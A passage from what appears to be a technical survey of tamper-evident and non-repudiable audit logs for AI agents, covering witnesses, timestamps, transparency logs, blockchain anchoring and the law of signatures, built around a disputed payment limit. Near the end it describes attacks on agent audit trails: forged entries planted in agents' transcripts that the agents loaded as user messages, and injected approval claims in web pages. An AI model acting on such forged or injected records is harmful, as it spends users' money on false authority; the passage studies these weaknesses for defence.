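A stricter kind of witness checks the log's growth before signing. The log's keeper sends it a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's size and root hash, and a proof that the new checkpoint extends the last one. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that the witness adds its own signature only after verifying this proof. The user's software rejects any checkpoint that lacks the required signatures. To show log A to the user and log B to the auditor, the keeper would need signatures on both, and an honest witness that has signed one will refuse to sign the other.

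One honest witness is enough to show that a log has only grown, but several must sign to show that everybody sees the same log. If three signatures out of ten are enough, the operator can get one version of the log signed by three witnesses and a different version signed by three others, all six of them honest. agwa, a commenter on Hacker News, pointed out that a monitor would then need at least eight signatures, because any eight of the ten witnesses include at least one from any group of three.

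If every client requires signatures from k of n witnesses, any two groups of signers share at least 2k − n witnesses. The operator can equivocate only if all the shared witnesses are dishonest. With 7 out of 10, the overlap is at least four, so the scheme tolerates three dishonest witnesses. The same arithmetic explains why, in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, a colluding group of 1,000 cannot equivocate when there are more than 3,000 witnesses. Meiklejohn and colleagues let each client choose its own rule, and prove their protocol prevents split views as long as a threshold number of witnesses are honest.

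Witnesses ensure that the user and the auditor see the same R1, so a user who finds the wrong figure can object to the record the auditor will rely on. They don't check whether the figure is correct, and would countersign the log whether it gave the limit as 500 or 5,000. A single countersignature reveals little about the log's past, since it could be the first the witness made for that log. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, argues that its value lies in the future, because somebody will notice if the log's keeper later tries to erase the entry.

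*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) applies this design to agents. It packages the record of each agent run, signs it and enters it in a Merkle log, with one log for each customer organisation. Independent witnesses countersign the checkpoints. The paper is unusually explicit about what a checker must still trust, including the software that captures events, the holder of the signing key and the witnesses. The guarantee covers only runs that reached the log, and somebody has to keep and monitor the old checkpoints. NovaFabric can export evidence for outsiders to verify with standard tools, but no independent verifier has tried this yet.

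Finding enough independent witnesses may be the harder part. Transparency.dev reports 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small purpose-built machines held by trusted custodians, but one Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for the whole network. Transparency.dev also lists development witnesses from that team but advises against relying on them. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a witness from another organisation, but its operator warns that the witness is likely to run into bugs. An operator that wanted seven unrelated organisations to countersign its log would probably have to recruit some of them itself.

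### Timestamps from an authority

RFC 3161 is an internet standard for trusted timestamps. The operator sends only a hash to a timestamping authority, so the authority never sees the log. The authority adds the current time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result as a token. NovaFabric attaches such a token to each sealed run so that a checker does not have to trust the clock of the machine that ran the agent.

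A token on h5 from before the user's complaint would show that the operator did not add a zero to R1 in response to the complaint, but not that h5 was the only head. The authority signs whatever hash it receives without comparing it with earlier ones, so the operator can get tokens for logs A and B within the same minute and decide later which log to present. A timestamp therefore prevents backdating but not equivocation, and works best alongside witnesses.

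### Transparency logs and receipts

A transparency log is an append-only log that people outside the keeper's organisation can check. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates from companies called certificate authorities, some of which have issued false ones. Browsers now require evidence that the authority submitted each certificate to public logs, where a website's owner can look for certificates that somebody else obtained in the site's name. These logs exposed rogue certificates from Symantec.

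*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) uses Tamarin, an automated tool for analysing security protocols, to test whether Certificate Transparency identifies the culprits after an attack. The plain version does so only if the log is honest. When a certificate authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to include it, typically within 24 hours. A dishonest log can break that promise or show different histories to different parties.

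Browsers could ask the log for proof that it includes a certificate, but the request would reveal which site the user was visiting. None of the major browsers for which Treitz found information makes this check. Google has a partial substitute in Chrome. Users who opt in send some of the log's promises to include certificates to a Google monitor, which checks whether the log kept them. Treitz shows that this kind of auditing can remove the need for an honest log. Gossip, in which people compare the log's signed roots, cannot, because comparing roots does not reveal a certificate that the log left out of every version.

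For an agent's records, a receipt should therefore contain a proof of inclusion instead of a promise. The IETF's architecture for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) requires this. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which the IETF has published as a proposed standard, describe the steps:

1. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service.
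2. The service checks the signature and applies its published registration policy.
3. It adds the statement to its log.
4. It returns a receipt, a signed proof that the statement is in the log.

Anyone who trusts the service's public key can check the receipt offline, without asking the service or the issuer.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts SCITT, which was designed for software supply chains, to AI agents. The operator signs a record of each consequential action, such as a payment, and an independent custodian runs the transparency service. The custodian rejects a record if its sequence number leaves a gap or the hash it gives for the previous record does not match. Emirdag states that the tamper-evidence guarantees are void if one organisation fills both roles, and that an operator and custodian who collude can fabricate or suppress evidence.

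Emirdag also writes that SCITT guarantees that two checkers cannot see different versions of the log. Birkholz and colleagues require this, but they leave each service to achieve it, for example with trusted hardware or a consensus protocol. Emirdag's draft uses an ordinary hash chain and assumes the custodian is honest, so a user who doubts the custodian as well as the operator would still want witnesses to countersign the log.

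The operator can also decline to submit a record. Birkholz and colleagues advise checkers to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This helps if the operator relies on the record, but not if it wants the record to disappear. In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives the agent's call signs its own receipt and publishes it to a log with witnesses. The payment company could then log R4 without the operator's help, but it could not log R1, which it never saw.

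No common format exists yet. The IETF draft *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) lists seven other drafts for similar records. One of them, Emirdag's, was due to expire on 15 October 2026.

### Anchoring on a public blockchain

A public blockchain is a log that many independent computers keep together, under rules that make old entries very hard to change. It can replace a witness when two parties cannot agree on one. *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* applies this idea to a public log of software signatures, and *Agent Flight Recorder* applies it to agents and measures the results.

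The recorder first links events in a hash chain. It then groups every N events into an epoch and builds a Merkle tree over them, with root M(t) for epoch t. Finally, it chains the epochs together:

R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

For the first epoch, 32 zero bytes replace R(t−1). The operator puts the 32-byte R(t) and a pointer to the previous epoch on the blockchain, but no event content. To check an event, a verifier hashes the event's record up to M(t), combines the result with R(t−1) and compares that with the value on the blockchain. If somebody deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch's pointer refers to a root that nobody can supply.

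The researchers tested detection on a synthetic log of 10,000 events. They edited, deleted or reordered events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end. They also created forks, in which a second recorder continued from the same beginning with a different history.

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
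| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed edits and deletions only at the final event, which has no later event after it to expose the change. The Merkle layer caught those changes because the recorder had already fixed the final event's hash when it closed the epoch. Each branch of a fork is valid by itself, so only a comparison with the anchored roots revealed the fork.

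These rates depend on what the attacker can rewrite. The chain's 90% detection rate implies that the test left later hashes unchanged. An attacker with full control of the log would recompute those hashes and the Merkle roots, so the 100% in the third column holds only if the checker has a root from before the change, which anchoring provides. The fork result follows almost directly from the design, since a different history produces a different root.

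The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Closing an epoch takes longer because the recorder must prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. With 100 events per epoch, this raised the 99th-percentile recording time to about 30 milliseconds, but a production system could do the work in the background. The researchers also replayed 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent and found the same general pattern.

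The main choice is how often to anchor. An attacker can rewrite an epoch until the operator anchors it, so longer epochs cost less but leave more records exposed. The next table gives the cost of anchoring 100,000 events at one event per second. A layer-2 chain is a cheaper network that batches transactions and settles them on a main chain, here Ethereum.

| Events per epoch | Exposure window | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 chain |
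|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | About 8 minutes | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The researchers measured the computation each deposit used over 100 transactions on a test network, then converted it to dollars at assumed fees and an Ether price of $2,500. Real prices will differ, but the cost gap between the two networks is so large that few operators would choose the main chain.

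The purchasing agent works much more slowly than one event per second. If it makes one payment an hour and leaves five records each time, an epoch of 100 events takes 20 hours to fill, and the operator would have most of a day to rewrite R1. It should anchor after every payment, which at these prices would cost about a quarter of a cent each time.

In another test, the researchers planted failures in simulated incidents and searched the logs for them. A text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured records returned only the relevant one. This improvement came from the records' named fields, not their cryptography. In a simulated dispute between two organisations, every version of the log contained the answer, but only the anchored version let a neutral party verify it without trusting either side's key or server.

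The researchers wrote both the incidents and the queries, and did not build a timestamping authority or transparency log for comparison. They suggest that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be simpler and cheaper for parties who already agree on an auditor. That seems right for the purchasing agent, since the user's contract with the operator could name the witnesses. A blockchain is more useful between strangers, such as two companies whose agents delegate work to each other.

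Verifiers must all check the same place for the log's roots, even if they don't know each other. The roots are stored in a contract, a small program on the blockchain, and each verifier has to know which contract and account belong to the operator. An operator that gave the user one address and the auditor another could anchor log A at the first and log B at the second. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests publishing the address in a signed manifest. At a single address, the first root for an epoch counts, and a later conflicting root is evidence of misbehaviour.

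### Operators that anchor late

An operator that chooses when to anchor can delay until a user complains. If the user disputes the payment before the operator has anchored R1, the operator can still change 500 to 5,000 and anchor the altered record. An outside monitor could watch for irregularly timed anchors, but a blockchain outage would also delay them, so the operator could blame an outage for a delay it chose.

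Emirdag's draft requires the operator to submit each record within 300 seconds of capturing it. But the operator's software writes the capture time, so an operator that has held a record back can enter a later one. The record of the instruction might then have a later time than the payment service's record of the payment, which an auditor could notice.

A stronger rule would have the gateway hold the payment until the user's software has proof that R1 is in a countersigned log. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a public directory of encryption keys that similarly waits for a new key to appear in the log before offering it to anyone. The directory publishes checkpoints up to once a second, and a delay of a second or two would hardly matter for an invoice.

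The operator could also hide recent records by showing an auditor an old checkpoint. Valsorda's first version allowed this. The corrected version checks the time on the witnesses' signatures.

### Checks that nobody makes

Crosby and Wallach's warning that tamper-evidence requires auditing also applies to logs with witnesses. According to Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, people often do some of the necessary checks and assume the rest are done. Certificate Transparency works as well as it does partly because website owners have a strong reason to search for false certificates in their own names.

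In the payment dispute, only the user knows whether they typed 500, so no witness or auditor can tell that R1 is wrong. The user's software should therefore fetch R1 from the log as soon as the operator records it and compare it with what the user entered, since few people would do this by hand. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes, as future work, that operators put up a deposit that anyone can claim by proving fraud. That might encourage people to look for forks, but not for a wrong figure in R1, which only the user would recognise.

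### A hash without its record

Nobody can read R1 from a 32-byte root. If the operator loses the record and no copy exists elsewhere, the anchor proves only that a log existed. The operator can also keep the record and refuse to show it. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each event under its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can read only those three. This protects the other users' privacy, but the auditor must rely on the operator to hand over the keys.

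An outsider cannot tell a lost record from a withheld one, as Valsorda notes about the original keys behind the directory's hashes. The contract should therefore state what happens if the operator cannot produce a record that it anchored, for example that the user's account of the limit stands. A user who keeps a copy of R1 and its random number should store the proof of inclusion with them, because a court needs it to check the copy against the anchored root.

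## Non-repudiation, and how it differs from tamper-evidence

An inclusion proof and a countersigned root can satisfy a court that R1 existed before the payment and has not changed since, but they do not show who wrote it. If R1 gives the limit as 5,000 euros and the user denies setting it, the operator needs evidence connecting the record to the user, which a chain of hashes does not provide.

Non-repudiation provides that connection, but a record can be non-repudiable for one party and not for another. If the payment service signs R4, it will struggle to deny the payment later, but its signature does not bind the user.

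### What the standards cover

RFC 4949, the IETF's security glossary, explains that a non-repudiation service provides evidence that a third party can later use to resolve a dispute, but cannot stop a party from making a denial. The passage is quoted in *The Myth of Non-Repudiation*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines non-repudiation more strongly, as the ability to prevent parties from denying that they sent or received transaction data. Taken literally, this is impossible, since a user can deny anything.

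The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a series on producing such evidence. The general part, *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020), covers how to generate, transfer, store, retrieve and verify evidence, but not how to settle the dispute. ISO/IEC also require a defined security policy and take the legal environment into account. The contract between the purchasing agent's user and its operator should therefore state which signatures count and how a judge or arbitrator should check them.

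There are several kinds of non-repudiation, because parties can deny different things. *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* (McCullagh and Caelli, 2000) quotes a draft ISO guideline that lists eight. The last column applies them to the user's instruction, R1.

| Kind | What the evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Who is responsible for the content | The user signs the limit |
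| Sending | Who sent the message | The user's software signs the transmission |
| Origin | Approval and sending together | The user approved R1 and sent it |
| Submission | A delivery service accepted the message | A messaging provider confirms that it took R1 |
| Transport | The delivery service handed the message over | The provider confirms that it gave R1 to the operator |
| Receipt | The recipient got the message | The operator signs a hash of R1 |
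| Knowledge | The recipient recognised the content | The operator signs a reply that repeats the limit |
| Delivery | Receipt and knowledge together | The operator got R1 and read the limit |

Evidence of origin protects the operator if the user denies giving the instruction, and evidence of receipt protects the user if the operator claims it never arrived. In this dispute, evidence of knowledge may be the most useful. If the operator's system has to send back the limit as it interpreted it, the user's software can detect that 500 has become 5,000 before the agent pays anything. A signed hash of the original message would not reveal the error.

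### Technical and legal non-repudiation

Engineers and lawyers use "non-repudiation" differently, and McCullagh and Caelli argue that the confusion had begun to affect legislation. In the technical sense, a valid signature proves that it was made with the matching private key. In law, a person can always contest a signature. They can call it a forgery, or admit making it and argue that fraud, undue influence or another party's unconscionable conduct led them to sign.

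The two senses can place the burden of proof on different sides. Under the common-law rule for paper, if the user denies a signature, the operator must prove that the user made it. A civil court decides on the balance of probabilities, and a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The technical sense implies that once a signature verifies, the owner of the key must prove that somebody else made it, or is not allowed to contest it at all.

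McCullagh and Caelli criticise Article 13 of the United Nations Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a template for national laws, for shifting the burden in this way. Under that article, a recipient who correctly applied an agreed checking procedure may treat a message as the sender's until the sender gives notice that it was not. Australia kept the paper rule, and its Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 binds people only to messages they sent or authorised.

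Article 13 also attributes a message to a party if a system programmed "by, or on behalf of" that party sent it automatically. This wording would probably cover an agent's payment request. It is less clear whether Article 13 would attribute the request to the user or the operator, because the operator programmed the agent and the user only instructed it.

Neither rule works well if the signature was made on an ordinary computer. A user can hardly prove that a malicious program signed R1 and then deleted itself, and an operator can hardly prove that no such program existed. McCullagh and Caelli conclude that neither side can produce the necessary evidence unless the signing happens on a trusted system.

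Even if there is proof that the user signed, the user may have other defences. The Slaw column lists several: the signer was under age, drunk, under duress or mistaken, or a consumer protection law invalidates the agreement. Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995 presumed that the person named in a certificate intended to be bound by the signature. Critics objected that many people could lose control of their computers. The column sums up their objection in an imagined headline, "grandma chooses weak password, loses house". Utah later repealed the Act.

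An operator with a valid signature can therefore still lose, and a civil court may find emails and earlier payments convincing enough for an operator to win without one. Non-repudiation is best understood as strong evidence on one question, whether this party made this statement.

### From a signature to a person

To get from a signature s on R1 to the user, the operator needs five premises:

1. The signature verifies for R1 under a certain public key.
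2. Nobody without the matching private key could have made it.
3. The key pair belongs to the user.
4. Only the user could make the private key sign.
5. The key was valid at the time of signing.

If all five premises hold, the user signed R1. Cryptography supports premises 1 and 2 so well that a judge may treat them as certain. Suppose the judge is 90% sure of each of the other three and the doubts are independent. The chance that all three hold is then 0.9^3, or about 73%. That would satisfy a civil court but should not lead to a criminal conviction.

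If the signature verifies, the user might accept it but object that it was given for another occasion. If the signed text says only "pay this invoice", the operator could present it again to justify a second payment. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested this kind of reuse with signed human approvals for agents. He submitted one approval 1,000 times within its 300-second validity period. A verifier that checked only the signature and the time accepted all 1,000 copies. When it also recorded each approval's unique identifier, it accepted only one. The signed bytes of R1 should therefore include a unique identifier as well as the amount, the currency and the period covered.

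**Nobody else could have made it.** This premise depends on a mathematical problem remaining hard. For Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, the problem is computing discrete logarithms on a particular elliptic curve. If someone solves it in ten years, anyone will be able to forge a signature and backdate it to today. A trusted timestamp from before the breakthrough shows that a signature existed when nobody could forge one. The timestamp must also remain secure, so a long-term archive has to renew it periodically with newer cryptography.

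**The key belongs to the user.** A public key is only a number, so somebody has to connect it to a name. If the operator keeps the list of users' keys, it can create a key pair, register the public key under the user's name and sign R1 with the private key. Mason (2003) notes in *The evidential issues relating to electronic signatures I* that a certificate authority might also issue a certificate to an impostor. It is better for the user to register the key with an organisation the operator does not control, or to include its hash in the contract that both sides sign.

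**Only the user could make it sign.** This is usually the weakest premise. Mason observes that technology can show, with high probability, that a signature was attached to a message, but cannot prove who used it. A relative, a colleague or a hacker might have had access. Poor security on the computer weakens the inference that its owner signed. The user may also have pressed the button without understanding a confusing screen.

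McCullagh and Caelli compare this with signing on paper, where an independent witness can watch the person sign. A certificate authority is not such a witness, since it only checks identity before the signing. In place of a witness, they propose a signing system whose source code independent evaluators have examined. They give the example of Australian shops, which attach a highly trusted PIN pad to an untrusted cash register. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be a small device that displays "limit: 5,000 euros" on its own screen and signs only after the user enters a PIN. Even if the operator's web page showed a false figure, the device would show the figure it was about to sign.

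A company can also require several people to sign. In Fernandez's version of this rule, k of n registered people must sign the same text. In 2,000 tests, an attacker who had one valid key but needed two tried either to forge the second signature or to use the same key twice, and the verifier rejected every attempt. The rule does not prove that any particular person signed willingly, but a thief would need to steal two keys.

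**The key was valid when the instruction was signed.** Suppose the user discovers that the key was stolen and revokes it at 14:00. The operator then presents an instruction with a signature dated 13:50. That date proves little, because a thief who signs at 15:00 can write 13:50. A timestamp of 13:52 from an outside authority would show that the signature existed before the revocation, but if the earliest timestamp is 15:05, nobody can tell whether it did. The operator should therefore obtain the timestamp before letting the agent pay.

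The time of the revocation needs outside evidence too. A user who regrets a purchase might claim to have reported the theft earlier, and an operator might claim that the report arrived later. A signed receipt for the report would settle this. The thief may still have used the key at 13:50, before the user noticed the theft, and the contract has to specify who bears the loss for that period.

### Why a shared-key tag fails

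A message authentication code fails at premise 2 because the party that checks the tag also has the key. *aiAuthZ* relies on such tags for users' messages. The user's software computes a tag over the user and session identifiers, a hash of the message, a random number and the time. The gateway recomputes the tag and rejects messages that reuse a random number it has seen before or, by default, fall outside a 300-second window.

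This works well for the gateway's own purposes. If an attacker hides "the owner approved this" in a web page the agent reads, the claim has no effect because it carries no tag from the owner's key. But *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that the gateway could produce a valid tag itself. The audit record therefore proves authenticity to the operator, but not to an outside adjudicator who does not trust the operator.

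The paper justifies this choice on the grounds that shared keys have lower overhead and less delay. For agents, the delay is a weak reason, since models take seconds to respond and a computer can check a public-key signature in well under a millisecond. Managing a private key for every user is a more serious problem, since people lose phones and forget passwords.

*aiAuthZ* also issues receipts as QR codes that contain a 16-byte tag. On average, 94% of them still verified after compression, resizing, cropping or a screenshot. None of 25 forgeries made with a wrong key passed, but this tests only forgery by outsiders, because the gateway has the right key. A separate Ed25519 signature over the image file failed after any re-encoding. But an Ed25519 signature is only 64 bytes, so it would fit inside the QR code. The slightly denser code could probably survive a screenshot and also convince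 a court.

Shared keys can support non-repudiation if a trusted third party holds them. ISO/IEC (2010) describes mechanisms that depend on such a party, which usually has to be online. Only one of the six mechanisms in ITU's X.813 framework is a digital signature. The others are a third party's security token, tokens used with tamper-resistant hardware, timestamps, a third party that relays the messages, and a notary.

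A later ITU recommendation, X.1159, has a third party generate the evidence instead of the user. This could suit consumers who will never manage a signing key. An identity provider could verify the user's identity and sign the spending limit on their behalf. If the user later denied approving the limit, the operator would have to rely on the provider's login records, so the provider should not belong to the operator.

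### What the non-repudiation theorem proves

Fernandez's paper contains a theorem named "Non-Repudiability". It concerns the Accountability Proof Block, a record for the moment when an agent has halted and a person must decide whether it may continue. The block has three parts:

- E, the system's evidence, which includes the time, the cause of the halt, a unique identifier and a hash of the agent's activity so far
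- D, the person's identity, decision, reason and the scope of the decision
- σ = Sign(private key, canon(E) ‖ canon(D)), where canon is a standard way to turn a record into bytes

The theorem states that, given a valid block under a registered key, no efficient adversary can find a different decision D′ that also verifies with the same evidence E, except with negligible probability. Since D′ differs from D, canon(D′) differs from canon(D). If the old signature σ were also valid for canon(D′), the adversary would have forged a signature, which the proof assumes nobody can do for Ed25519.

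So no second statement fits the signature, and an operator cannot turn a manager's signed "deny" into "resume". This is useful, but it is much weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that no principal can deny an act for which a valid block exists. The manager could still say that somebody else used the key.

The proof also covers only the original signature. A manager who has the private key can sign "deny" and then "resume" for the same halt, and both blocks will verify, so a court would need to know which came last.

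Non-repudiation must also hold against a dishonest signer who chose the key, whereas unforgeability protects an honest signer from other people. Ed25519 checks a signature (R, S) with an equation that is essentially S·B = R + h·A, where B is a fixed point on the curve, A is the public key and h is a hash that depends on the message. If a user registers the curve's identity element as A, the term h·A vanishes. Any signature with R = S·B is then valid for every message, and the user can claim to have signed a limit of 500. Rejecting such degenerate keys at registration prevents this.

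The paper states most of its other assumptions: only the person holds the private key, the agent's system cannot change the list of public keys, and stolen keys are out of scope. These amount to premises 3 and 4. For premise 5, the verifier checks whether the key was active at the time stated in E, which the agent's own system wrote. The verifier also requires that time to be within 300 seconds of its own clock. This limits backdating when the approval arrives, but an auditor who checks the record months later needs a timestamp from an outside source.

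Fernandez's experiments mostly confirm that the software follows the design. The verifier caught all 1,800 attempts to alter, forge or replay a block. In another test, the list contained a wrong public key for one person, and the verifier rejected all 1,000 of that person's genuine signatures. It would be more dangerous if an insider replaced a person's public key with the insider's own and then signed as that person, because every check would pass.

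### Records that both sides sign

The user's signature on R1 binds only the user. To show that the operator accepted a limit of 500, the user also needs the operator's signature. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a transcript system for chatbot conversations in which both sides sign. It notes that plaintiffs in lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies have submitted whole conversations as evidence. Without cryptographic protection, trusting such transcripts means relying on seized devices, admissions or an assumption that nobody edited the company's logs.

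VCT treats each question and its answer as one entry in a hash chain. If the user edits an earlier question or asks for a new answer, the chain branches and the old version remains. A Merkle tree combines the ends of all the branches into one root per conversation, and another tree combines those roots into one root for the account. The user and the server both sign the account root, so one pair of signatures covers the whole history.

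To share an excerpt, VCT copies the chosen entries into a new hash chain, and both sides sign its last hash. The recipient can then check the excerpt without relying on a link that the server could change. The signatures do not show what the person who shared it left out. For conversations with 21 KB of text, the security data added 0.9% to storage, and the main cryptographic operations took at most a few milliseconds.

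In the purchasing agent example, the user's software could run the comparison suggested earlier before joint signing, and refuse to sign a root that covered a misread limit. Once both parties had signed, neither could change 500 to 5,000, or the reverse, without the other's key.

But one side has to sign first. If the user signs and the operator never does, the operator has evidence against the user, who has none against the operator. The signed instruction could state that it is valid only with the operator's countersignature. The operator could then still ignore the instruction, but could not rely on it without producing its own signature. Alternatively, a trusted third party could collect both signatures and release them together.

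The user's software must also be independent of the operator. VCT derives the same signing key on each of the user's devices, so the server does not have to copy private keys between them. That would not protect a user who signs through a web page the operator supplies, because the page could sign a different figure or send the key back to the server.

### Four ways to keep the payment records

The difference between the two properties is easiest to see by keeping R1 to R5 in four ways:

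- **Neither property:** the operator keeps the records in an ordinary database table.
- **Tamper-evident only:** the operator chains the records and an honest witness stores the last hash, but nobody signs a record.
- **Non-repudiable only:** each producer signs its own records, which the operator keeps as separate files.
- **Both:** each producer signs its records, the operator chains them and the witness stores the last hash.

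The table assumes that the witness received its hash before any tampering, and that the premises about the user's key hold.

| Event | Neither | Tamper-evident only | Non-repudiable only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator later changes 500 to 5,000 in R1 | Nobody can tell | The hash no longer matches | The user's signature no longer verifies | Both checks fail |
| The interface stores 5,000 when the user typed 500 | Nobody can tell | The chain preserves the wrong figure | No user signature fits 5,000 | No user signature fits 5,000 |
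| The user set 5,000 and denies it | One word against another | One word against another | The signature refutes the denial | The signature refutes the denial |
| The operator deletes R3 | Nobody can tell | The hash no longer matches | Nobody can tell | The hash no longer matches |

Signatures therefore protect the content of each record but don't prevent someone from removing a record. Suppose the user signs a limit of 5,000 on Monday and a new limit of 500 on Thursday, and the agent pays 4,800 on Friday. The operator discards Thursday's instruction and shows the court Monday's. The signature on Monday's instruction is genuine and all five premises hold, yet the payment broke the limit in force on Friday.

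A witnessed chain exposes this deletion if Thursday's instruction was in the chain when the witness received the hash. If the operator never added it, the chain has no gap and all the checks pass. The user then needs the operator's signed receipt for Thursday's instruction, which is the kind of evidence the ISO guideline calls non-repudiation of receipt.

A log can also use both chains and signatures and still lack one of the two properties against its operator. Fernandez stores signed approvals in a chain of authentication codes. The software detected all 500 attempts to change, delete or reorder entries, but the attacker in those tests did not have the chain's key. An operator with that key could delete a signed approval and recompute the later codes. Unless someone outside holds an earlier value from the chain, only the signatures on individual approvals protect the log against the operator.

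### How published schemes treat the two properties

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026, first version) proposes a standard log format for agents. The format requires a hash chain. It also allows an optional signature, for cases that require "cryptographic non-repudiation", and an optional outside timestamp. The document is an individual submission to the IETF, not an agreed standard.

An optional signature makes the format easier to adopt, but who signs matters more. The signing procedure uses the private key of the agent, which the operator runs, so a signature could help a user prove that the operator's system made a record but could not refute the user's denial. The format also has no record type for a user's instruction. Its seven types cover tool calls and their responses, decisions, delegation, escalation, errors and the agent's life cycle. R1 would appear at most as an optional hash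 of the agent's input, so the parties would need a separate signed copy to learn whether the limit was 500 or 5,000.

When an operator deletes a record's content under this format, an auditor can still connect the record to the next one but can no longer verify who signed it. The operator replaces the record with a substitute that contains the original's hash and signature. That hash covers the complete record, including the signature, but the signer signed a hash of the record without the signature. Storing the signed hash as well would fix this.

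The four-level scale in *Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.), which runs from 0 to 3, has a related problem. Level 3 requires signatures on entries or batches, but its definition does not mention chains. A folder of signed files would therefore score 3 even though any file could be deleted unnoticed, while an unsigned chain with a good witness would score 2.

The paper treats a higher score as at least as good for auditability, so an operator could replace a witnessed chain with signed but unlinked records, gain a point and lose the ability to detect deletions. Two separate scores would avoid this, one for how well changes to the log as a whole can be detected and one for how well each record identifies its author. The second score would need a value for each party, since the operator's signature cannot replace the user's.

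The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers the two subjects in separate controls in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. AU-10 requires irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions, which the organisation selects. NIST's standard baselines include AU-9 for every system but AU-10 only for high-impact ones.

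An agent is a process acting for an individual, so AU-10 could apply to the payment request as well as the instruction. The word "irrefutable" is too strong for any signature, for the reasons McCullagh and Caelli give. AU-9 is weaker than tamper-evidence in one respect, because an operator might satisfy it with good access controls, which protect the log from intruders but don't let an outsider detect changes by the operator's own administrators.

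### Undeniable existence and undeniable authorship

Some designs use "non-repudiable" for something closer to tamper-evidence. In the IETF draft *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) apply the word to records in a transparency log. They write that once the log has issued a receipt, nobody can deny that the record existed with that content when it was registered.

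With the receipt, no one can deny that the record existed, but authorship is undeniable only for the party that signed it. Suppose the operator signs an R1 that gives the limit as 5,000 and registers it on Tuesday. The operator can no longer deny submitting this record, because the record carries its signature. The user cannot deny that the record existed on Tuesday, but can still say, perhaps truthfully, that the figure was the operator's mistake.

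Kuehlewind and Birkholz separate this from attestation, which they use to check whether a record is authentic. Attestation can show what software was running when the operator's system produced R1. That may make a misread figure less likely, but it does not show that the user approved 5,000.

In their architecture, the user can express an intention as a prompt, an approval or a signed grant. In the payment dispute, the form used affects what the log can prove. If the operator registers a typed prompt, the log proves only that the operator had recorded those words by a certain time. If the operator registers a grant signed with the user's key, a court can also use the record against a user who denies the grant.

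## Separating those who produce records from those who keep and read them

In the payment dispute, the operator's software writes R1 and the operator's staff can edit it. This violates a basic principle of record-keeping, that whoever produces a record should not be able to alter it afterwards and whoever reads it should not be able to write it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites NIST controls AC-5 (separation of duties) and AU-9.

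### What each half of the principle protects

Separating producers from keepers prevents producers from hiding their own acts. Suppose the gateway failed to check the limit before the agent paid 4,800 euros. If the operator can edit R3, it can add a check that never ran, and the control will appear to the auditor to have worked. A witnessed hash chain would reveal the edit, but separation prevents it, because the gateway can only add records to a log that somebody else keeps.

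The second half of this separation, denying readers write access, protects the producers of records. Suppose an insurer can write to the log. To avoid paying a claim, it could add a false instruction lowering the user's limit to 500, to make it look as though the operator ignored that instruction. Even if the insurer never does this, an operator faced with a genuine and damaging record can claim that the insurer wrote it, and nobody can disprove that. Write access for readers therefore weakens non-repudiation.

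Signatures prevent an insurer without the producer's private key from writing in the producer's name, but not from deleting records. Shared-key tags are worse, because every reader who can verify the log can also forge entries. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the trusted machine T can forge any entry in the log.

The keeper has to write to storage, but it doesn't have to compose records. It can store the records that producers sign and add only a position and a hash to each. Giving the producer, keeper and reader separate accounts achieves little if one administrator controls all three.

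### Agents that write their own transcripts

Most agents break the first half of the principle because they write their own transcripts, in files that their tools can modify. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) contrasts them with ordinary programs, whose audit trail comes from the operating system's kernel. When the researchers placed a forged entry in the transcripts of three command-line agents and resumed the sessions, all three loaded it as a message from the user. A purchasing agent with this weakness could forge a user message that gives it a limit of 5,000.

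A harness is the program that runs the model's loop, calls the tools and saves the transcript. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it. The other thirteen kept no such log.

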